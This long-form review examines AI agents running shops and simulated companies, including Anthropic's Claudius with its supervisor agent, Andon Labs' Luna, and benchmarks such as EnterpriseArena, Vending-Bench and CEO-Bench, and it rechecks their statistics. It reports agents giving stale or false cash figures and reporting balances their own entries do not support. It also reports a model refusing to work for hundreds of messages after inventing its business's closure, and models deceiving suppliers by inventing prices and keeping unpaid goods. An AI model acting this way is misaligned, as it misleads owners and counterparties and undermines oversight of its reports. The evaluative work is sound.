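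After the appointment, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash also refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

Those increases could easily have cancelled the savings, because a discount gives up part of a sale and a refund gives up all of it. For example, if the shop had been granting 100 discounts of $5 and ten refunds of $20 each month, cutting the discounts by 80% would have saved $400, and tripling the refunds would have cost an extra $400. Anthropic published the proportions but not the dollar amounts, and concluded that the business may have begun making money despite its chief executive.

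Cash also made smaller mistakes. In one message, it reported quarterly revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. On some mornings, Anthropic's staff found that the two agents had been messaging each other all night and had drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". Similar runaway activity used up HurumoAI's credits, but here the agent responsible for discipline was taking part.

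### Why the supervisor approved so much

Cash approved eight requests for every one it refused, but some customers probably deserved their refunds, so the onion contract is clearer evidence that Cash was lax. An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions, with the deal to be settled in January. Claudius raised no objection, and Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Cash cancelled the plan after a human colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

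Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius. Some arithmetic helps to show why that matters. A bad deal goes through only if the shopkeeper proposes it and the supervisor then approves it:

$$P(\text{bad deal}) = P(\text{proposed}) \times P(\text{approved} \mid \text{proposed})$$

In an invented example, a shopkeeper proposes a bad deal in 20% of cases. If the supervisor approves a fifth of those, only 4% of cases end badly. But if the supervisor finds the same proposals attractive for the same reasons and approves nine in ten, 18% end badly, and the supervisor has achieved almost nothing. The important factor is the supervisor's approval rate for bad deals, which is likely to be high when one model's training has shaped both agents.

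The subordinate agents probably obeyed the chief executive, but its decisions were often poor. Andon Labs describes a deployment with the same structure, in which two agents ran daily operations under a chief executive agent. In months of work, the company never saw an operations agent overrule or sidestep the chief executive.

The agents also tended to overreact when they talked to each other. Andon Labs found that their messages to one another were wordier and more grandiose than their messages to customers, and became more extreme over time. Once, when customers wanted refunds and the human staff had not answered for a while, the chief executive agent wrote page after page about a "nuclear" payment crisis and filled its task list with meaningless entries.

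The shared model is still a plausible cause, but nobody tested its effect separately. Anthropic could have done so by running Cash on another company's model and leaving Claudius unchanged, or by removing Cash for a month while keeping the new tools.

### What helped instead

Anthropic says forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among the changes that helped most. When a customer requested a new product, Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic.

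New tools dealt with particular failures from the first phase. The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, which made it easier to avoid selling at a loss. Payment links let it collect money before it placed an order. It also had a web browser for comparing suppliers, a customer database and a way to set itself reminders.

These measures have an advantage over a supervisor like Cash because a purchase price on the screen doesn't depend on a second judgement by the same model. The happy hour episode also suggests they could help. The agent worked out its losses as soon as somebody asked, and a procedure can require the same calculation before every sale.

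A third agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise and made a profit on many products, even some tungsten cubes after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them in-house. Anthropic attributes part of this success to the clear division of work, which left Claudius to focus on food and drink.

Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York, London and a second machine in San Francisco. The agents still fell for simple tricks. An employee told Claudius, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted to name the new chief executive "Big Dawg", and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also lent an installation to the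 Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Larger shops and newer models

Andon Labs has since given agents bigger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, under an agent named Luna. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) says Luna "effectively acts as the chief executive officer". Luna had $100,000, a corporate card, two human employees and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). It designed the brand, chose the stock, commissioned a mural and interviewed the staff, far more than Claudius had to do.

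Luna made familiar mistakes in the larger job. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that Luna told callers it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, although the shop sells no tea. Luna also kept ordering too many candles. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) adds that Luna bought 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the spare 999 on sale.

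The best-documented case concerns an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook that allowed a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal if the lateness continued. At that rate, the employee would have been late for the third time by about the fourth shift. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reproduces log extracts in which Luna excuses the employee each time. The handbook counted only unexcused lateness, so Luna's politeness may have kept any of these late arrivals from counting toward a warning.

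Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning, because it had no record of an earlier formal step. Staff then told Luna that formal conversations had already taken place, and it recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. People had also reminded Luna of the rule and supplied the fact that led it to recommend dismissal, although press reports called this the first time an AI boss had fired a human.

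Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, and a later model made little difference to this weakness. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that in July, when Luna ran on Claude Fable 5, it logged "no issue" after an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna could react quickly to a single alarming event, as when it immediately ordered back an employee who had left the shop empty in the middle of a shift. But it learned about lateness through a series of polite messages, each easy to excuse, and nothing in the harness tallied them.

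Luna also went offline at times. During one outage in June, two doctors visiting the shop wanted to buy mugs, but the employee on duty had no authority to take payment. According to The Next Web, the doctors then exchanged emails for about two weeks with an agent that sent broken payment links and sometimes didn't reply, and the mugs arrived in pieces.

The shop has yet to make a profit. Its bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Five months' rent alone comes to $37,500, so how bad the drop is depends on which costs are paid from the account.

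Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported a success after two weeks, though a café with an AI manager can expect curious visitors that early. Willison (2026), citing the company's own account, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff thought they would explode.

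Comparing Claudius with Luna can't show how much the models improved, because Luna also had a larger job. Luna might have done well running Claudius's refrigerator.

### No human shopkeeper to compare with

The experiment didn't compare Claudius with a person given the same refrigerator, customers and starting money, or with a fixed rule such as adding 30% to cost and refusing all discounts. Either comparison would help separate the agent's mistakes from the problems of a bad business. For example, Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that offered it free, and no shopkeeper would have sold much of it there.

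The comparison between the two phases is also weak. Anthropic changed the model, instructions, tools and management during the same months, and notes that there was no clean break between phases. Customers also grew tired of pressing for deals, so some of the 80% fall in discounts may have happened because fewer people asked.

Those customers were unusual. Andon Labs counted several attempts to trick its agents at each site on most days, and accepts that this made the experiment somewhat less realistic. An ordinary office would probably have produced fewer absurd sales. But an AI finance chief that controls real money will attract people with stronger motives to deceive it than an engineer's wish for a cheap tungsten cube.

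The operators have commercial interests. Anthropic sells the models, and the start-up advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" on Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco boutique except to market the company behind it. Both firms have published plenty of embarrassing material, so their accounts are easier to trust about failures than about the technology's promise.

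People also did more of the work than the publicity suggests. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the original idea as a business run with no human input, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agents needed a great deal of human support. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reported that people signed the lease for Andon Market and helped with permits. Human approval of purchases also limited the losses. Pranksters once created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to agree to sell them MacBooks for $5 each, but the laptops never shipped because a person still had to place the order.

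## Simulation tests of an AI finance chief

Anthropic's shop had no human comparison, but a simulated company can provide one. Han and colleagues published such a simulation, EnterpriseArena, in March 2026. The earlier list of a finance chief's duties comes from their rules. They put 11 models in charge of a simulated lender's finances and had two finance professionals do the same job. They also published month-by-month accounts of what the agents did in two failed runs as the money ran out.

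### The simulated lender

The company makes consumer loans. It starts with $15 million in cash, no debt and 5,000 borrowers with an average loan of $10,000, so its loan book is worth about $50 million. A new loan uses cash immediately and brings in interest only later, so a lender can run out of cash while it is growing.

A run lasts 132 monthly steps, or 11 years. Each month the agent may make up to 20 calls to four tools. It can check the bank balance, read the company's financial records, look up past market data, or project the cash flow from assumptions it supplies. It then closes the books, asks for funds or passes, and the month ends.

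The harness erases the conversation at the end of every month, but the agent can keep notes in a notepad. Each month's prompt includes the five latest notes, and the agent has to search for older ones. Notes don't count towards the 20 calls.

The company's profit margins, customer growth and success in collecting payments vary at random and differ between runs. But every run goes through the same good years and the same downturn, because interest rates, unemployment and stock-market measures follow the real figures from January 2015 to December 2025. The dates are disguised so that a model can't recognise the pandemic and recall what came next.

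If the cash balance falls below zero in any month, the run ends with a score of zero. A company that lasts all 132 months receives

$$\text{Score} = 5 \times \text{revenue of the last 12 months} + \text{cash} - \$5{,}000 \times \text{tool calls}$$

For example, a company with $4 million in yearly revenue and $60 million in the bank, whose agent made 300 tool calls, would score 20 + 60 − 1.5, or $78.5 million.

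### The odds on a request for money

A successful request brings in 70% to 100% of the sum after one to six months, and every value in each range is equally likely. Suppose the agent asks for $10 million when its chance of success is 50%. The average payout is 85% of the request, so the expected amount is

$$0.5 \times 0.85 \times \$10\text{M} = \$4.25\text{M}$$

Half the time, the company gets nothing. Otherwise it gets an average of $8.5 million, which takes an average of 3.5 months to arrive.

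If the company needs the money within three months, a single request with a 50% chance of success has a 25% chance of bringing it in on time, because half of successful requests take four months or more. Asking again in each of the next two months raises the chance to about 43%. An agent that starts six months ahead and asks every month has a chance of about 89%.

The odds also change with the company's history. The chance of selling shares depends on stock market sentiment, and each successful sale cuts that chance by a quarter, so after three sales it is 42% of what it was. The chance of getting a loan depends on credit conditions. Once the company's debt exceeds half of its equity, that chance also falls steadily, reaching zero when debt is about 1.17 times equity. In an appendix note, Han and colleagues contradict their own rule that a borrower doesn't know the interest rate when asking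 for a loan.

### How the agents did

The professionals kept the company in business in every run and averaged $152.2 million. The best agent, running on Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B, averaged $78.8 million. These are the published averages, with the agents ordered by the capital they raised.

| Player | Runs survived | Score | Months lasted | Capital raised | Months spent closing books | Months passed |
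|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two professionals | 100% | $152.2M | 131 | $207.1M | 94.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $78.8M | 117 | $92.4M | 28.1% | 58.4% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | $29.2M | 69 | $73.0M | 9.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | $26.1M | 96 | $61.9M | 10.0% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | $20.0M | 63 | $31.3M | 26.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | $16.1M | 68 | $26.7M | 17.0% | 60.9% |
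| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | $16.0M | 69 | $25.9M | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0% | $0 | 50 | $11.4M | 4.2% | 88.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | $0 | 50 | $9.1M | 20.1% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0% | $0 | 43 | $5.5M | 14.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | $0 | 43 | $1.7M | 0.6% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | $0 | 38 | $0 | 6.9% | 92.5% |

Most bankruptcies came between months 40 and 60, when the economy worsened. Most agents had raised little money by then. The professionals had raised large sums in the first 20 months and held more than $150 million at their peak, so the downturn did them little harm.

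Han and colleagues partly attribute the professionals' success to regularly closing the books, which kept them informed. The agents' results don't support this well. Mistral Small closed the books in a fifth of its months and never survived, while Qwen3.5-397B never closed them and survived once. Capital raised matches the agents' results much better, ranking them in the same order as their scores. Some of this match is circular, because a company that lasts longer has more time to raise money. But Llama 3.3 70B never raised a dollar and lasted 38 months on average, which is roughly how long the starting cash lasts.

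### GPT-5.4 stops working

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 as its most capable model for professional work. As a simulated finance chief, it passed in 99.1% of months but went bankrupt in every run. The published log covers one 59-month run.

The agent began well. In the first month, it made nine tool calls and found the main danger in the cash flow statement. The business had generated only $170,000 from operations in a year, while its new loans exceeded repayments by $52.1 million. The agent wrote that to survive, the business had to slow its growth or raise capital soon.

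The agent then ran the forecasting tool on its default settings, which assumed a lending rate of 6%, even though it had just noted that market rates were far lower. The forecast showed cash doubling to $30.6 million in 12 months, so the agent decided it had no immediate need to raise money. It never returned to its first analysis.

The forecast looked right for two years, and cash peaked at $40.3 million in month 24. By then the agent had largely stopped checking the company's finances, and it used no tools in 15 of the 26 months after the first. In month 27 it gave the cash balance as $37.4 million, the previous month's figure, when the company held $34.4 million.

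Cash fell to $1.9 million in month 34 and recovered to about $15 million by month 52 without the agent doing anything. The agent did not resume checking the balance after this near miss. In month 54 it wrote that cash was strong and that it did not need to use tool calls. The company had $13.9 million in the bank, and a balance check would have lowered its final score by $5,000. In month 58 the agent called cash "healthy at $6.3M" when only $0.55 million was left, and the company ran out of cash a month later.

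Each monthly message contained a calm explanation, but the company went bankrupt in all five runs while its finance chief was passing instead of acting. Only one of those runs seems to have included a request for funds, which secured a loan of about $8.7 million.

Han and colleagues conclude that the fault was "not poor judgment but a failure to maintain engagement". Judging by the log, both seem to have played a part. In the months they quote, the agent gives reasons for passing that would have been fair given the balance a month or two earlier. The harness could fix part of the problem by printing the current balance at the top of every prompt, much as Anthropic's inventory system showed Claudius what each item had cost. That wouldn't have helped in the opening month, though, when the agent had the right figures but used a forecast instead.

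The agent also kept saying that it wanted to avoid dilution, the reduction in existing shareholders' percentage of a company when it sells new shares. A real finance chief should care about dilution, but EnterpriseArena's score doesn't factor it in, so an agent with this normal professional instinct was at a disadvantage.

GPT-5.4's figures were true when it first read them, but it kept using them after they were out of date. Nothing in the log resembles the false saving from Navan's virtual finance chief.

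### Qwen3.5-397B forecasts without acting

In the other log, which covers 34 months, the agent running on Qwen3.5-397B consulted market data 46 times and ran 45 forecasts. But it checked the bank balance nine times and never opened the company's financial records.

The agent spent most of its effort choosing a growth rate for the loan book. It tried 0.89%, 2% and 3% a month in the forecasting tool, moved to 3% in month 18, and then ran more forecasts, which confirmed the choice. Meanwhile, the actual loan book shrank from $29.3 million to $28.3 million and then to $27.5 million.

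None of the three monthly actions sets a growth rate. GPT-5.4 wrote during its run that it had no direct control over growth. Qwen3.5-397B seems to have treated a growth assumption it typed into a forecast as a decision about the company. A forecast that assumes 3% growth will show 3% growth whatever the business does. Each new forecast therefore agreed with the plan, and the agent took this as evidence for the plan.

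As cash fell, the agent ran even more forecasts, three in month 30 and four in month 31. It asked for emergency funds in month 33, with $261,000 left. Even if the request had a 50% chance of succeeding, the chance of the money arriving within a month was one in twelve, and the company failed.

Han and colleagues conclude that using the tools heavily without acting in time is no better than doing nothing. In these two logs it was worse: the company run by Qwen3.5-397B, the heavy tool user, failed more than two years before the one run by the idle GPT-5.4. Across all the runs, however, Qwen3.5-397B's companies lasted longer, averaging 69 months to GPT-5.4's 43, because in other runs it did raise money. Its one surviving company scored about $80 million, although the agent never closed the books.

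An owner could easily miss this kind of failure, because a finance chief that sends a new forecast every month, with its assumptions set out and three scenarios compared, looks diligent. It is more useful to check when the agent last compared a forecast with actual results, which it apparently never did in this run.

### Checking the survival figures

Han and colleagues' headline finding is that only 16% of the agents' runs survived, but the survival rates of the 11 models in their table average 19%. The average is 16% only without Gemini 3.1 Pro. The text describing which models survived also omits the model, so Gemini's results probably arrived late.

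The table's bottom row gives an average survival rate of 26% and an average score of $28.2 million, but these figures are correct only if they include the human professionals along with the eleven models. The average score for the agents alone is $16.9 million.

The table lists five runs for every model, but Gemini's 50% survival rate is impossible with five runs. Its average score and spread fit two runs, one that went bankrupt and one that survived with about $52 million. On that reading, nine of 52 runs survived, or 17%. The 26% figure overstates the agents' success because it includes the humans' results.

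The small number of runs is a bigger problem for comparisons between models. A model with a one-in-five chance of surviving each run would still fail all five about a third of the time, so the table doesn't show that the models at 20% are better than those at 0%. Han and colleagues also emphasize that Qwen3.5-9B beat its relative Qwen3.5-397B, which has about 44 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The smaller model survived four of its five runs and the larger one survived one. If the two were equally good and survived five of the ten runs between them, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

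GPT-5.4's passing is much firmer evidence than its survival rate. It rests on more than 200 monthly decisions, nearly all of them the same.

### What the score rewards

The professionals' average score was $152.2 million, of which $136.7 million was cash. The remaining $15.5 million or so came from revenue, which the formula multiplies by five, so their companies were earning only about $3.1 million a year at the end. The opening loan book would have earned about as much at the 6% that the forecasting tool assumes. After 11 years, the professionals' companies were about the same size as at the start but held a large amount of cash from outside funders.

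The formula encourages raising money and leaving it unspent. Selling $10 million in new shares and keeping the proceeds adds $10 million to the score, as much as an extra $2 million in yearly revenue. The formula doesn't subtract anything for dilution or for debt the company still owes at the end. The professionals raised an average of $131 million from shares, and real investors would question why so much of it was left in the bank.

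The simulation also rewards large funding requests too much. Under the published formulas, the chance of success doesn't depend on the amount, so a request for $80 million is as likely to succeed as one for $1 million. The professionals made four or five requests each, and about three succeeded, bringing in roughly $69 million per success. Qwen3.5-9B made about 16 requests per run, and about four succeeded, but it asked for far less and raised about $24 million per success.

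The study lacks a simple baseline, such as a fixed rule that requests $80 million in shares every month until two requests succeed, then closes the books every month until the end. If the chance of success starts at 50%, this rule needs fewer than five requests on average and raises $136 million. It involves no analysis, and it might well beat every agent in the table. Until somebody runs it, it is hard to know how much of the gap between humans and agents comes from financial judgement and how much from working out that the simulator rewards a few very large requests.

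*CEO Arena* (2026), a later test in which agents run competing companies, includes a simple control of this kind, a company whose manager takes no action. In EnterpriseArena, the runs by GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B nearly serve as such a control, though they were not intended to.

### Two human players

The human baseline comes from two people, one with more than eight years of experience in enterprise finance and the other with more than 14. Han and colleagues give the same description of the two experts who checked the simulator's accounts, but don't make clear whether they are the same people. If they are, the players had already studied complete runs, unlike the agents, and may have known how the company behaves over 11 years and perhaps when the downturn comes.

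With only two results, an average and a standard deviation (*s*, the usual measure of spread) are enough to recover both:

$$a,\,b = \text{average} \pm \frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The two professionals borrowed $76.0 million on average, with a standard deviation of $107.4 million, so one must have borrowed about $152 million and the other nothing. By the same calculation, one scored about $173 million and the other about $131 million. The human averages therefore combine two quite different strategies, both of which worked.

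GLM-5, a large open model, went bankrupt in four of its five runs. In the other it reached $146 million, a better result than one of the professionals achieved. An agent could evidently play the game at a human level, but GLM-5 did not do so reliably, and for a finance chief four bankruptcies outweigh one excellent result.

The explanation that the professionals kept themselves better informed has another weakness. Over 11 years, they each closed the books about 124 times but made only about 26 tool calls, and an agent uses the tools to read the results of a closing. The professionals' screen may have displayed the statements without a call. If it didn't, they mostly closed the books without reading the results. That would make sense, because closing costs nothing and a player who isn't raising money that month has no more useful action to take.

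### The revised test

A revised version of the paper by Han and colleagues extends the test to 23 models and four agent frameworks, the software that makes up most of the harness. The survival rate is 15.4%, close to the original figure. Larger models still don't reliably do better. The earlier evidence for this was a single comparison between two Qwen models, and the revised version adds more.

The tests used four agent frameworks, so the agents' poor odds are less likely to be due to one bad framework. But an average over 23 models is a poor guide to how well the best one performs, and someone hiring an AI finance chief would choose the best combination of model and framework they could find.

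The revision also traces how failures spread from observation to the timing of actions and then to the size of funding requests. The two logs fit the early part of that sequence. GPT-5.4 stopped checking, so it found no reason to act, while Qwen3.5-397B checked its own projections and acted when $261,000 remained. The professionals' enormous requests suggest why the sequence includes size.

Memory loss probably contributes too. He, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested agents in *YC-Bench*, a simulated start-up where agents also lose their history unless they write it down. They found that notepad use was the strongest predictor of success. This doesn't prove that notes would have saved GPT-5.4's company, because agents that take good notes may also be better in other ways.

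### Closing a real company's books

In EnterpriseArena, the AI finance chief does no bookkeeping. When the agent closes the books, the simulator computes correct statements from its own ledger, and no lender or auditor relies on anything the agent writes. The agent can misread the accounts but can't enter a false figure in them. The test therefore doesn't measure whether an agent would fabricate records, which would worry most owners at least as much as a badly timed loan.

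Penrose Labs, a New York research team, released AccountingBench in 2025. According to ifa, a trade outlet for financial advisers, AI models had to close the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, using one year of its financial data. A certified public accountant did the same work for comparison. After the first month's close, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's.

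Penrose's researchers were less positive about the months that followed. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* gives the general verdict in its title. A decline over time is easy to understand in bookkeeping, because each month starts with the previous month's closing balances. If an agent records a payment twice in January and nobody corrects it, the cash balance is still wrong in June, even if every later entry is correct.

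New errors then add to the old ones. For example, an agent might add a new error of 1%, or $10,000, every month to an account with a balance of $1 million. If the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, they partly cancel, and the balance is typically off by about $35,000 after a year. If they all go in the same direction, as they would if the agent misunderstood one kind of invoice, the balance is off by $120,000. A one-month test would show the same 1% error in both cases.

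A wrong balance is also easy to hide. A bookkeeper whose total differs from the bank's by $10,000 can look for the cause or add a $10,000 entry to remove the difference. Comparing the totals won't catch this, so someone has to check which document supports each entry.

FinBalance, a later test, includes a check of that kind. Models turn source documents into journal entries (records of individual transactions) and combine these into a balance sheet. According to PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation*, the researchers recomputed the balance sheet from each model's own entries and found significant gaps between it and the one the model had reported. The reported totals can't have come from the entries alone. The models also often produced entries with plausible amounts but failed to link them properly to their source documents.

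An owner could run the same check cheaply with ordinary accounting software, which can add up an agent's entries and compare the total with its report. The software wouldn't have the blind spots that Seymour Cash shared with Claudius. It would still miss an invented entry that the agent had also included in the report, so someone would also need to compare a sample of entries with the invoices.

### Strong at tasks, idle in the job

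Newer models still make a mistake much like the one GPT-5.4 made in its opening month. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes month-end tasks at fictional companies. More than 40 accounting professionals wrote and solved the tasks. A model might find a discrepancy early, then omit or contradict it in its final journal entry. Mercor attributes 79.2% of Claude Fable 5's failures, 75.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 59.1% of Muse Spark 1.1's mainly to reasoning. It concludes that helping models find information won't be enough.

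These figures are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often each model failed. An AI judge did the grading and agreed with expert graders 97% of the time.

On separate accounting tasks, GPT-5.4 ranked first of 19 models in DualEntry's *AI Accounting Benchmark* (2026) in March 2026, the same month EnterpriseArena recorded it as passing. It scored 77.3%, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. The tasks included classifying a payment, writing a journal entry and reconciling a bank statement. ERP News reports that models exceeded 90% on classifying transactions and on journal entries, but did much worse on the month-end close.

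The scores from DualEntry, which sells accounting software, need some caution. The company lists only 12 questions on the month-end close, so each is worth more than eight percentage points of that category. Results also vary strangely between rounds. GPT-4 scored 19.8% in March, according to IT Brief UK, but 39.8% on the same tasks in a later round. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.6% in March, and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 79.2% in the later round. Such jumps are more likely to come from changes in how the company ran the test than from changes in the models.

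GPT-5.4 answered more than three-quarters of DualEntry's accounting questions correctly but let a simulated company go bankrupt in all five EnterpriseArena runs, and that contrast is still too large to dismiss. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) write in *CEO-Bench*, their own test of long-running management, that models are increasingly proficient at short, isolated tasks, while the skills needed over long periods remain largely untested. Each of DualEntry's 101 tasks gave the model a specific question to answer, whereas the EnterpriseArena prompt left the agent to decide what information it needed, "if any". By month 58, GPT-5.4 had decided that it needed none.

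## Simulation tests of an AI chief executive

A chief executive has far more to decide than the finance chief in EnterpriseArena, including what to charge, which customers to pursue and what to improve. Several research groups have built simulated companies in which an agent makes all of these decisions for months or years. *AutoVend* (2026) lists half a dozen such tests for shops alone, from a single vending machine to four online stores that share a warehouse. The vending machine test came first, and Andon Labs ran it before putting Claudius in charge of a real shop.

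### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent emailed wholesalers, ordered stock, set prices and told a helper agent when to load the machine or collect the cash. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could write notes and look them up. The score was the agent's net worth at the end of a run.

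Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218. The one person who tried the job, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's results varied widely, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

Most collapses began when the agent tried to load goods that hadn't arrived yet. A wholesaler would confirm an order and give an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent would tell its helper to load the goods, and the helper would report an error. Waiting until the afternoon would have solved the problem, but several agents treated the error as a disaster.

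In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent sent out notices of a system failure and then falsely announced that it had closed the business. The simulator had no way to close a business, so it kept charging $2 a day, and the agent reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the harness prompted it to continue, the agent replied that "The business is dead". It kept refusing for nearly 700 messages because of the closure it had made up, although it still had $476.

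Other models failed differently after the same mistake. An agent running on o3-mini wrote that it was advancing to the next day but never called the tool to do so, and repeated this for about 1,300 messages. One running on Claude 3.5 Haiku demanded $30,926.50 from a supplier that had in fact delivered, and shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second. Agents rarely recovered, but one running on Gemini 2.0 Flash declared the business a failure, then several hundred messages later noticed the date on an old delivery email and went back to selling.

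### Whether full memory caused the collapses

Many agents traded well for weeks before they failed, so Backlund and Petersson checked whether the failures began when the agents' memory filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day the memory filled up with the average day sales stopped. The correlation was only 0.167 (1 would mean that the two rose exactly in step), and they concluded that full memory alone could not explain the failures.

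That figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose average and worst results are identical and so probably come from a single run. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even this higher figure wouldn't show that memory was to blame, because an agent that writes more each day both fills its memory and reaches the 2,000-message limit in fewer days.

A longer memory is not an obvious remedy for these failures. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled. Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory.

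The contents of the agent's memory may have mattered more than its size. After an agent has written a hundred messages about a failed business, its prompt is full of them, and the model continues from that text. Backlund and Petersson didn't test this. They could have cleared the history of a collapsed run, shown the agent its actual stock and cash, and seen whether it resumed trading.

### Where the successor stands

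In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with the same $500 and runs the machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and scores the agent on its final bank balance.

In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the models then listed with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182. The published spread for Astra is about $1,100. One run that ended near zero would have made the spread several times larger, so none of the five can have collapsed the way Sonnet's shortest run did. Andon Labs estimates by calculation that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, but nobody has shown that a person would reach that amount.

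The newest results, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), show a different kind of misconduct, with all three models deceiving their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and contradicted suppliers about agreed terms. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, second only to Astra. That score includes no deduction for the unpaid goods, which the owner of a real company would have to answer for.

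Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for an earlier model. Andon Labs found no instance of the deception it had seen in recent Claude models, and Opus 4.8 earned much less than earlier Opus models. Results from one model can't establish that honesty reduced its earnings, but a high balance in this test partly measures how well an agent persuades simulated suppliers, which are also language models.

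### A software company for 500 days

Chen, Narasimhan and Liu designed CEO-Bench at Princeton to avoid that weakness. Explicit rules determine almost everything that happens in it, so the agent can't make a profit just by being persuasive. The researchers published it in June 2026 and have since revised it.

The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional software subscription company, for 500 days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it holds at the end. If the cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops. The agent has a database of 19 tables, along with 34 tools that it calls by writing and running programs. It can set prices and usage limits, buy advertising, fund product development, add computing capacity, pay for market research and negotiate with large customers. It can take any number of actions in a week.

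At the start of each simulated week, the harness clears the agent's history, keeping only the standing instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. This happens about 70 times in a full run.

Customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can find only by paying for research. Ordinary customers subscribe when a plan satisfies

$$\text{quality they perceive} \;\geq\; \text{quality they require at that price}$$

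and cancel at a billing date if no plan does. The agent can't see either side of this inequality. It has to infer them from sales, cancellations, complaints and a simulated social media feed. Both sides also move. Support delays and overloaded servers lower the perceived quality, while competitors' launches raise the required quality.

Suppose the agent cuts its development budget by $5,000 a day. The cash balance improves immediately. Some weeks later, a competitor launches a better product, and customers begin to find NovaMind's quality too low for the price. They leave as their monthly bills fall due, and each cancellation damages the company's reputation, which reduces the number of new customers in the following months. An agent that judges itself by the bank balance will therefore rate its performance highest just as the damage begins. By the time the balance starts to fall, the agent's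 memory has been cleared several times since it made the cut.

### Few profits and many bankruptcies

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. They used the best run of each for most comparisons.

| Manager | Runs that went bankrupt | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no language model | – | $15.76M |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.63M |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.31M |
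| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.40M |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | $71,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 3 | $64,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 3 | $60,000 |
| GLM 5.2 | 2 of 3 | $54,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $44,000 |
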